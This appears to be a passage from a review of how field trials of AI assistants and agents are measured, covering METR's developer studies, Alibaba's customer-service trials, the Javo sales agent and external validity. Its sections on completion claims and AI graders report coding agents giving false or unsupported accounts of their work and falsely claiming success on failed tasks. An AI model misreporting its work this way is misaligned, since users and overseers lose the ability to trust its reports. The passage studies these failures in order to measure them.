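The results of the blood test trial changed from year to year. In the first round of screening, stage III and IV cancers were 19% more common in the group with the test. They were 5% less common in the second and 12% less common in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible, because the first round would uncover cancers that had been growing unnoticed for years. A trial that stopped after one round could have made a useful test look harmful. Sasieni and colleagues plan to analyse deaths three and six years after the final visits, although the trial was not designed to be large enough to detect a difference in deaths.

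Short follow-up also exaggerates overdiagnosis, because some of the extra cancers would have been found later without screening. Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, simulated this for ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer confined to the milk ducts. The share of cases that appeared to be overdiagnosed was 27% two years after screening ended, 21% after ten years, and just under 20% from about 20 years onward. MASAI's two years of follow-up are therefore too short to show how many of its extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

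The benefits of an AI assistant may appear before the harms. Lobentanzer describes a randomized trial in which students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the other students. Measuring only how quickly the students finished their work would not have revealed this difference.

### Outcomes that appear after only one decision

The selective labels problem from Dane County affects anyone who tests a risk score on court records. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 600, of whom 120 reoffend. Had the judge released everyone, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 400 reoffended, to 52%, if all of them did.

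*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* gives two conditions for replacing such a range with a single estimate. Among defendants whose files look the same, the judge's decision must be unrelated to how they would have behaved if released. The judge must also have released some defendants with each kind of file. The first condition is as doubtful here as it was in Dane County.

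Randomizing the score helps only if researchers keep all defendants in the analysis, including those detained. Suppose that, in a second group of 1,000, a judge who sees the score releases 500 defendants and 80 reoffend. The reoffending rate among released defendants has fallen from 20% to 16%, which looks like better judgement. But 480 people were free and stayed out of trouble in the first group, compared with 420 in the second. The score prevented 40 people from reoffending but also led the judge to detain 60 more who would have stayed out of trouble. The 16% rate leaves out those detentions, and whether the result is an improvement depends on how one weighs a crime against a needless detention.

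Child protection has the same problem. *Ground(less) Truth (2023)* notes that agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the children they investigate. A tool trained to predict placements may therefore give a low score to a child in danger if the agency has rarely investigated similar children.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to take outcomes from a source that the treated agency does not control. The blood test trial used England's national cancer registry, and the Colorado trial used hospital records. But independent records can still be affected by detection bias. A social worker who visits a child may send the child to a doctor for an old injury, so Grimon and Mills left out hospital visits in the first 30 days. They got similar results when they left out 60 days or none. They also found no significant change in less urgent hospital visits,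 which might have fallen if families had become less willing to seek care.

Blinding keeps people's expectations from influencing the results. In the blood test trial, everyone gave blood before being randomized, and the researchers stored the comparison group's samples untested. At first, neither the participants nor the trial staff knew who was in which group, but people who tested positive had to be told. Blinding is harder in trials of AI tools, because staff know whether they are using one. Researchers can still blind the people who assess the outcomes, although they may see only the written record, as in Kenya.

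Choosing outcomes in advance mattered especially in the blood test trial, because GRAIL, the company that makes the test, funded the trial and helped design and analyse it. The plan called for formal testing to stop at the first non-significant result, so the researchers could not present the fall in stage IV cancers as proof of a benefit. But a plan can specify an outcome that responds too slowly. Before the trial, simulations based on simplified assumptions about how cancers develop predicted a fall of about 20% in stage III and IV cancers. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* proposes checking a surrogate in several steps, starting with whether patients' survival differs by stage at all.

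Reporting several measures together, as in the table above, makes it easier to see when a surrogate leads to a different conclusion than the other outcomes. This works best when the measures have different weaknesses, because five measures taken from the same doctors' notes can all be wrong for the same reason.

### Asking the users

The easiest way to measure the time generative AI saves is to ask its users. Doctors' impressions of the time AI scribes saved them were a poor guide. Lobentanzer describes one trial in which software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and another in which they underestimated a real gain. Because the errors go in both directions, researchers cannot correct such estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

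Satisfaction ratings have a related weakness, because users can complain only about mistakes they notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction in cases where a user had caught a coding agent making a false or unsupported claim, compared with 18% in a sample of messages from other sessions. But some users in those other sessions may also have received false reports without knowing it.

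*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Users could then rate a new version more highly because its mistakes are harder to spot.

### Tasks marked complete

A company might instead count how many tasks its agent marks as complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure (2026)* compared such claims with the changes made in the underlying databases. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly announce completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. At that rate, an agent that failed at 20 of 100 tasks would report about 95 successes instead of 80. The rate of false claims varied from 13% to 89% between models, so ranking models by reported completion would partly reward false claims.

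Yang and colleagues took a random sample of real coding sessions and compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Their accuracy figures for detecting such claims imply that about a fifth of all the claims they could check were false or unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, but the agents had not done enough to establish them.

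In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was still unfinished. The test results were genuine, and a trial that used them as its outcome would have recorded a success.

The random sample matters because users don't find every false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents (2026)* cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Yang and colleagues explain that the analysis identified reporting problems when a developer had objected to them. False reports that nobody checked are therefore missing from the data, which is another form of selective labels. *Babysitting AI Agents (2026)* quotes a user who discovered only later that an agent had not properly updated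 one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

Researchers can check an agent's reports more reliably if the software around the agent keeps its own log of commands and results. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each report with this log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact false or unsupported. When they simply asked the same model to look for such claims, it found only 60%. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and even a complete log may not show whether the work reached the person who asked for it.

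### AI models as graders

Checking thousands of tasks by hand is expensive, so developers often use one AI model to grade another's work. Li tested this on 35 versions of a coding agent that had each tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three AI graders read the bug reports and the agent's fixes without running the code. Li then compared their verdicts with the results of each project's tests, which are imperfect but do run the code.

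For a typical version of the agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed fixes and the other two graders accepted about 66%. On the same bugs, the graders also accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half.

This can make an update look like an improvement when it is not. Suppose an old and a new version each fix 60% of bugs, and the grader accepts 90% of the good fixes from both. It accepts 40% of the old version's bad fixes but 60% of the new version's, because they are more convincing. The scores are

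old version: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70%

new version: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 78%.

The 8-point gain comes entirely from the grader. Li found a similar case in which an update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points according to the tests, but two of the graders showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Most comparisons were less misleading. The graders ranked the 35 versions in roughly the right order, and their average error when comparing an old version with a new one was 3.8 points. Errors of that size matter most when two versions have similar success rates, as successive versions often do.

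*Catching One in Five (2026)* argues that developers should measure how many defects an AI grader misses and correct the reported quality accordingly. The correction works only if they measure the grader's errors on the version they are evaluating. In the example, a developer who used the error rates from the old version would estimate the new version's success rate as

(0.78 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 76%,

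which doubles the false gain to 16 points. In Li's data, correcting the scores in this way increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

AI graders did much better in *SecRespond (2026)*, which tests how agents respond to security breaches. They followed a detailed scoring guide, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with a human expert's, though they graded slightly more strictly. Precise criteria probably help, but close overall agreement does not rule out larger errors for some agents than for others.

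The reasons for the errors are less clear. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* attributes the errors to graders' tendency to trust a confident final message. But when Li randomly varied whether graders saw the coding agent's final message, seeing it did not make them accept significantly more failed fixes. The explanation may hold for only some kinds of task.

Letting a grader inspect the evidence does not always solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune (2026)* describes an AI grader that confirmed from a database that an agent had correctly moved all 200 rows. The grader still gave the agent a failing grade after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. Researchers should therefore blind AI graders as they would human graders, by removing earlier verdicts and any sign of which version did the work.

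Li recommends checking both versions on the same sample of tasks against a trusted standard. Once researchers had checked 80 tasks, adding the AI grades narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%, so the grades saved little work.

A trial that compares an agent with human staff needs the same kind of check. Software can log everything the agent does, while a worker's mistake may leave no trace, which could make the agent look worse, as the prescription tool did. Researchers could instead randomly sample finished cases from both groups and have assessors check what the customer or patient received, without knowing who handled the case.

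## What have field trials of AI assistants and agents at work found?

Field trials are easier to run in an office or call centre than in a police district, because a worker may finish dozens of tasks a day and software already times many of them. Researchers have used such trials to test AI assistants, which draft text or code for workers, and more recently AI agents. The results range from a 19% slowdown among software developers to a 10% increase in revenue on shopping and booking sites.

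### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools made experienced software developers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

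Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

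Listing the tasks in advance gave the trial a fixed measure of success. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). AI can raise both counts even if developers get no more done, because it may write longer code and developers may split one change into several.

Becker and colleagues estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

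and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval from 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they expected to need about 1 hour 31 minutes with it and actually needed about 2 hours 23. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

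The evidence that the developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The interval for the slowdown only just excludes zero, but even at its lower end, the developers overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points. The developers also reported their own task times, but recording the hours spent on a task is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions.

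Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other nine. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to the time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's code. The setting probably mattered too, because these developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Lobentanzer also describes a randomized trial with a task that required no knowledge of an existing project. Freelancers in that trial built a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but estimated that they had gained only about 35%.

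### Fifty-seven developers and the tasks they held back

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR now paid $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported these changes in task time when developers could use AI:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in task time | 95% interval |
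|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant. But chance alone would produce a swing as large as the one from 19% longer to 18% shorter only about 2% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats the two results as independent. However, the ten who came back were not a random selection of the original 16, and METR considers the new data unreliable.

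The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time needed by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 12%. Those 80 tasks are still randomly assigned, so the trial gives a valid estimate for them, but not for the developer's work as a whole.

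This makes AI look worse than it is only if developers can tell which tasks it will speed up. The first trial casts doubt on that, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, suggests that they partly can. It estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

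The pay cut probably also discouraged people from taking part. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI mattered more, but both changed between the experiments, so the data cannot separate their effects.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. This problem is different because it happens after the coin toss and makes the two groups of tasks unlike. If each group has ten tasks, eight that take one hour and two that take six, the average is two hours. If AI makes no difference but developers abandon the two long tasks in the group without AI, that group's average falls to one hour, and AI appears to double the time a task takes.

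Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer may work on one task while an agent works on another. If they do this for an hour and record an hour for each task, the recorded total will be two hours instead of one.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and calls the data very weak evidence about how much larger. Most of the problems would tend to make the estimates too low. But some developers also said they now chose kinds of tasks that suited agents, and time saved on those can exaggerate the AI's value.

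### Time saved and value gained

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) describes a developer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each takes an hour, so the developer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the developer now finishes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a gain of 8/6 − 1 = 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 12/8 − 1 = 50%. The increase in the value of the developer's work lies somewhere in between:

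gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The gain on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The gain on new tasks includes work that nobody would have bothered with before, so it is too high. If AI cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the two figures would be 67% and 200%, from which we could learn little about value. The inequality also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task, and the 16 developers in METR's first trial did not know this.

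The developers in METR's study chose their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI on them. Their lists therefore probably fell somewhere between what they would have chosen without AI and what they would have chosen with it, which makes it hard to translate the measured time saving into value.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually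 keen on AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In this pilot study, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that gives an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8/4.4). This speed-up is the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not of AI over no AI. METR also chose the task, so participants couldn't hold tasks back, but the result is no longer tied to what people normally do at work.

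METR also studied a whole company, the AI developer Anthropic, without randomization. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A study like this can capture effects that a two-hour task cannot, but it has no comparison group working without AI. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

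### An assistant for Alibaba's new workers

Customer-service workers have less freedom to choose their tasks, which removes one of METR's problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Alibaba with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

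The trial covered about 2.56 million chats, enough to detect very small effects. In chats that lasted nearly eight minutes, workers with the assistant identified the problem 3.2 seconds sooner and finished 5.7 seconds sooner. Customers rated these workers 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale but were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which 38% of customers did.

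Workers used the assistant's suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. If the assistant made no difference to the other chats, it saved an average of roughly 20 to 27 seconds per chat in which workers used its suggestions (the complier effect), depending on how one averages its use.

The assistant seems to have made the best workers worse. Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their pre-trial customer ratings. The lower-rated workers gained most, but ratings fell in the top fifth and more customers came back with the same problem. The top workers used the assistant less than others, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. Alibaba's workers handle several chats at once, and when the top workers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer. Ni and colleagues suspect the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Lobentanzer describes a similar pattern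 in a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, whose productivity rose by 15% on average. The most experienced gained less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell.

### An agent with a human supervisor

Alibaba's second trial, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, took place in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent and 345 to work without it. The agent could handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Monitoring software handed a chat to the supervising worker if it detected trouble, and the worker could also step in unprompted.

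| Outcome | Assistant: all chats | Agent: chats it could handle | Agent: all other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | −0.412 | +0.091 |
| Customers returning with the same problem | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Across all chats in the agent trial, average length fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings. More than half of the time saved seems to have come from chats that the agent took no part in. Those chats became only 1.8% shorter, but they were 94% of the total, so they contributed about 1.7 percentage points of the reduction. The chats the agent could handle contributed about 1 point.

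This probably happened because the agent took some work off the supervisors, so they switched away from their other customers less often. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba's quality bonus applied to the other chats but apparently not to the ones the agent could handle, which gave supervisors a reason to focus on the other chats.

Supervisors took over about 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats. The researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one from the comparison group. When the monitoring software had flagged an upset customer, the chat took 41% longer than its match, the rating was 0.93 points lower, and the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to come back. When the software had flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities, the chat took 19% longer, but ratings stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that workers should step in before a customer gets angry.

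That advice is sensible, but customers were not randomly assigned to become angry. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but they could not use these to identify customers who would have lost patience with an agent. Such customers may be harder to please whoever serves them.

Stepping in before customers became upset would also have prevented little of the fall in ratings. Chats with upset customers accounted for less than a tenth of the agent's total and, by a rough calculation from the matched results, under a fifth of the fall. About two-thirds of the fall came from chats that the agent finished alone, which were 65% shorter than the chats they were matched with but were rated 0.86 points lower.

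These customers were no more likely to come back, so the researchers think they disliked how the agent talked rather than its solutions. That may be right, but customers who give up don't come back either, so the return rate could miss some of the agent's failures.

Alibaba gave each system to all its workers the day after that system's trial ended. That left no comparison group, so the trials can't show whether the top workers later adapted to the assistant or customers got used to the agent.

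### A sales agent on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* studies Javo, an agent built by further training a model on 4.6 million sales conversations. The paper's author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo. He discloses this and says the study was not registered and had no independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

From May to September 2026, an experiment on 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no AI agent, an agent called Javo, or a rival agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools and appearance. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the site's human sales staff instead.

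| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo and no agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| Javo and the GPT-5.2 agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Javo and human staff | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

The 10% gain is an intention-to-treat effect, averaged over all visitors, although only 8% of those offered Javo wrote to it. A gain of that size is plausible given an earlier field experiment, cited in the paper, in which an AI chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3%.

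The first two rows are harder to reconcile. If Javo earned 10% more than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent (1.10/1.169 ≈ 0.94). Perhaps a weaker sales agent puts customers off, but the paper doesn't report this comparison, even though both groups had millions of visitors. The 16.9% is also more than four times the top of the 1 to 4% range that Tannenbaum had expected.

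The comparison with human staff covers only visitors who started a chat, and people who want to talk to a machine may differ from those who want to talk to a person. Tannenbaum planned to check this by also comparing everyone assigned to each option, but the paper does not report the result. If the two sell equally well, Javo does so for far less money, since a conversation costs $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

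The paper also shows signs of haste. Its abstract contains a garbled sentence about the safety results, and the margin for calling Javo no worse than human staff is 10% in the plan but 7% in the results. Javo passes with either margin, but registration is meant to prevent such changes.

### Other trials at work

Lobentanzer also describes field experiments with GitHub Copilot at two large companies. Developers with access to it completed 13 to 22% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and about 8% more at Accenture, but the estimates are imprecise and many developers did not use the tool. Becker and colleagues distrust counts such as pull requests because a developer can split the same work into more of them.

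In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made developers more productive at coding, but colleagues then took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes, so the output of finished software rose by less than coding productivity. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it suggests that a trial that measures only how long one person takes to finish a task could overstate the gain to the firm. METR's first trial partly avoided this problem by counting the time developers spent on changes after review, but it did not count the reviewers' time.

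Researchers have also tested agents on set tasks. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), an agent helped administrators manage the rules that control who can log in to a company's systems, and their accuracy rose by 48% on average. The researchers did not measure whether the administrators came to rely on the agent too much, which matters in security work because one bad rule can let an intruder in.

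*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers doing paid tasks. AI raised the quality of their work by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale for ordinary tasks (p < 0.001) and by 0.27 points for agentic tasks, though the agentic gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). AI may help less with agentic work, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either (p = 0.11).

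### What the trials randomized and what they counted

| Trial | Assigned by chance | Main measure of success | Possible harms counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, early and late 2025 | Tasks | Time per task | None in the main results |
| Alibaba's assistant | Workers | Length of chat, ratings | Dissatisfied customers, repeat contacts |
| Alibaba's agent | Workers | Length of chat, ratings | Low ratings, repeat contacts |
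| Javo | Website visitors | Revenue per visitor, sales | Returns, cancellations, complaints, false claims, unauthorized offers |

Randomizing tasks gave METR a lot of data from few people, since each developer worked both with and without AI, but it also let developers choose which tasks to submit. METR has considered randomizing developers instead, so that each uses AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

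Alibaba could detect the agent's effect on other chats because it randomized workers. If it had randomized chats, the time the agent freed up would have benefited chats in both groups.

The choice of outcome matters as much. Alibaba's agent looks good on speed, bad on ratings and neutral on repeat contacts, so a company that measured only one of these would have got an incomplete answer. Judging an agent by revenue can even favour bad behaviour. In an offline test, a version of Javo trained without examples of rules it had to obey scored slightly higher at selling than the normal version (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01). But in a test of handling retail tasks while following the store's policies, that version succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the normal one.

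Despite its weaknesses, the Javo trial included the most thorough checks for harm. Visitors who saw Javo cancelled and returned orders about as often as those who saw no agent, and did not complain more. Auditors read random samples of 2,000 conversations each from Javo and the GPT-5.2 agent, without knowing which agent had written them. They found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. They also read 1,000 conversations with human staff, but the paper doesn't give the rate of such claims for staff, so we can't tell from it whether replacing them would mislead more or fewer customers.

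The auditors found no case in which Javo offered a discount or other terms that the shop had not approved. But finding none in a random sample of 2,000 conversations is consistent with almost 700 such offers across Javo's total of about 452,000, unless automated monitoring or customers' complaints would have revealed them.

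## Does a result still hold elsewhere, at scale and after the model is updated?

The Javo trial measured what one sales agent did for 100 websites between May and September 2026. A shop owner reading about it wants to know what the agent would do for a different shop next year. That depends on the trial's external validity, which is how far its result holds for other places, times, scales or versions of the system. Randomization does not provide external validity, because it makes the two groups within a trial alike but does not make the shops in the trial resemble other shops.

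### Why a result may not travel

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out this argument in 2018. A treatment usually works only under certain conditions, which they call support factors. For example, paying parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve the children's health where there is no working clinic. The average effect in a trial depends on how common the support factors were among its participants.

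Suppose a sepsis alert lowers the death rate by 4 percentage points on wards where a nurse is available to respond, and has no effect on other wards. If 80% of patients in the trial are on wards with an available nurse, the average effect is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points. In a hospital where 20% of patients are on such wards, the average effect is 0.8 points. The trial's estimate is correct, but that hospital would be wrong to expect the same benefit.

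Somebody could convert one figure into the other if they knew that free nurses affect the result, that no other difference between the hospitals does, and how many free nurses the second hospital has. The trial's headline result includes none of this information. Deaton and Cartwright point out that such adjustments bring back the kind of assumptions that randomization was supposed to make unnecessary.

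Advocates of trials reply that researchers should run more of them in different places. This has worked fairly well for programmes that pay families to keep their children in school. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 29 estimates of how such payments affected attendance, and 25 were positive. But they ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, so replication gave much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Replication can also fail completely if every trial so far shared a feature that the next place lacks. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects the farmer to feed it each morning because he always has, but one morning he kills it instead.

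Another reply is to design trials that test why a treatment works. In American experiments with a negative income tax, researchers gave families different combinations of a guaranteed income and a tax rate on earnings. They could then estimate how people responded to each and predict the effect of untested combinations. A trial of a hospital alert could similarly vary the number of alerts or the staff available to answer them. The original plan for the Colorado child protection trial would also have done this, through extra groups in which teams saw the reasons behind a score.

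Deaton and Cartwright also favour trials that test theories, so the disagreement is mainly about what to assume when nobody knows why a treatment worked. For AI, it seems unwise to assume that results carry over, since even a model's accuracy often drops in new settings. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Lobentanzer notes that an outside check on 38,455 hospital stays found only 0.63.

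### The sites that volunteer

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, had unusually good data for checking whether replication solves the problem. The company Opower mailed households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips on saving energy. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households.

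The letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101, about a quarter less. Allcott also tried to predict the later average from the first ten sites, using data on 508,000 households to adjust for differences such as electric heating. One method's prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high and another's was 0.66 points too high, overstating the effect by a third to a half. The second method did worse than making no adjustment. Electrically heated homes had saved more at the early sites and were more common at the later ones, so this method predicted a larger effect than at the early sites, but the actual effect was smaller.

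The early sites differed from later ones for several reasons. Many utilities began with the customers who used the most electricity and had the most to save. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and people there responded more to the letters. For-profit utilities, whose customers responded less, mostly waited until the letters had worked elsewhere. These decisions were reasonable, but because of them the first ten trials, though large and well run, poorly predicted the results of the next hundred.

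Hospitals that run trials also differ from those that don't. Allcott found that the ones that do are larger, have more advanced technology and have lower death rates among heart attack patients. He describes two 1990s trials of an operation on the neck arteries that admitted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. After the trials showed the operation was effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

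The problem could well be worse for AI. Opower's letters were almost the same everywhere and only had to be mailed, whereas a hospital has to connect an AI tool to its own records and fit it into its own routines. The bias can also go the other way. A hospital keen to test a new tool may already treat sepsis so well that the tool has little to add.

For the Opower letters, results from randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than a non-randomized study at the site itself, so Allcott does not conclude that researchers should give up on trials.

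### From pilot to rollout

Even within one organization, a pilot may do better than the rollout that follows. The first team to try a tool has often asked for it, and the vendor has good reason to send engineers when something breaks. In Kenya, AI Consult's measured effect grew after Penda Health coached its clinicians and appointed champions. A larger chain of clinics that bought the software without paying for the coaching might get only the weaker results of the first month.

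Who runs a programme can matter as much as its content. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and her colleagues conducted parallel trials of a programme that hired teachers on short contracts. A charity ran the programme in one trial and the government ran it in the other, where the effect was smaller. Vivalt found the same pattern across development trials in general.

Spare capacity can also run out. Suppose a hospital has an emergency team that can see ten extra patients a day. A pilot on two wards produces eight alerts a day, and the team responds to all of them. When the hospital extends the tool to ten wards, it produces 40 alerts a day and the team can respond to only a quarter of them. The benefit per alert falls by three-quarters, although the software is as accurate as before. The hospital could limit alerts to the patients at highest risk, but it would then be using a tool that the pilot didn't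 test. Raji and Liu list the warning threshold among the design choices that can change how people respond in a trial.

The number of people with access to a tool can be a poor guide to how much they use it. Lobentanzer describes a study of the Abridge scribe in which the share of doctors using it rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, while the share of notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%. If the doctors wrote similar numbers of notes, those using the scribe still used it for less than a third of their notes.

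### When the treatment itself changes

Opower's letter kept the same basic design for years, which made it possible to compare trials from different dates. The models behind AI agents change much faster. METR tracks them by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's capability update for the fourth quarter, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of

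2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10.

If a trial were published a year after its data collection ended, successors to the system it tested would therefore be able to handle tasks about ten times as long. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, which METR (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025, the tasks would be only about 3.3 times as long.

The pace of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the same holds for the latest estimate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 a year. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

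A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nobody can convert a time horizon into an effect in the field, either. For example, a customer-service agent whose model can write far longer programs may be no better at calming an angry customer.

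This problem mainly affects language models and the agents built on them. The formula behind the risk score in Colorado will stay the same until somebody refits it, and the danger is that families, laws and record-keeping may change in the meantime.

### What may outlast a version

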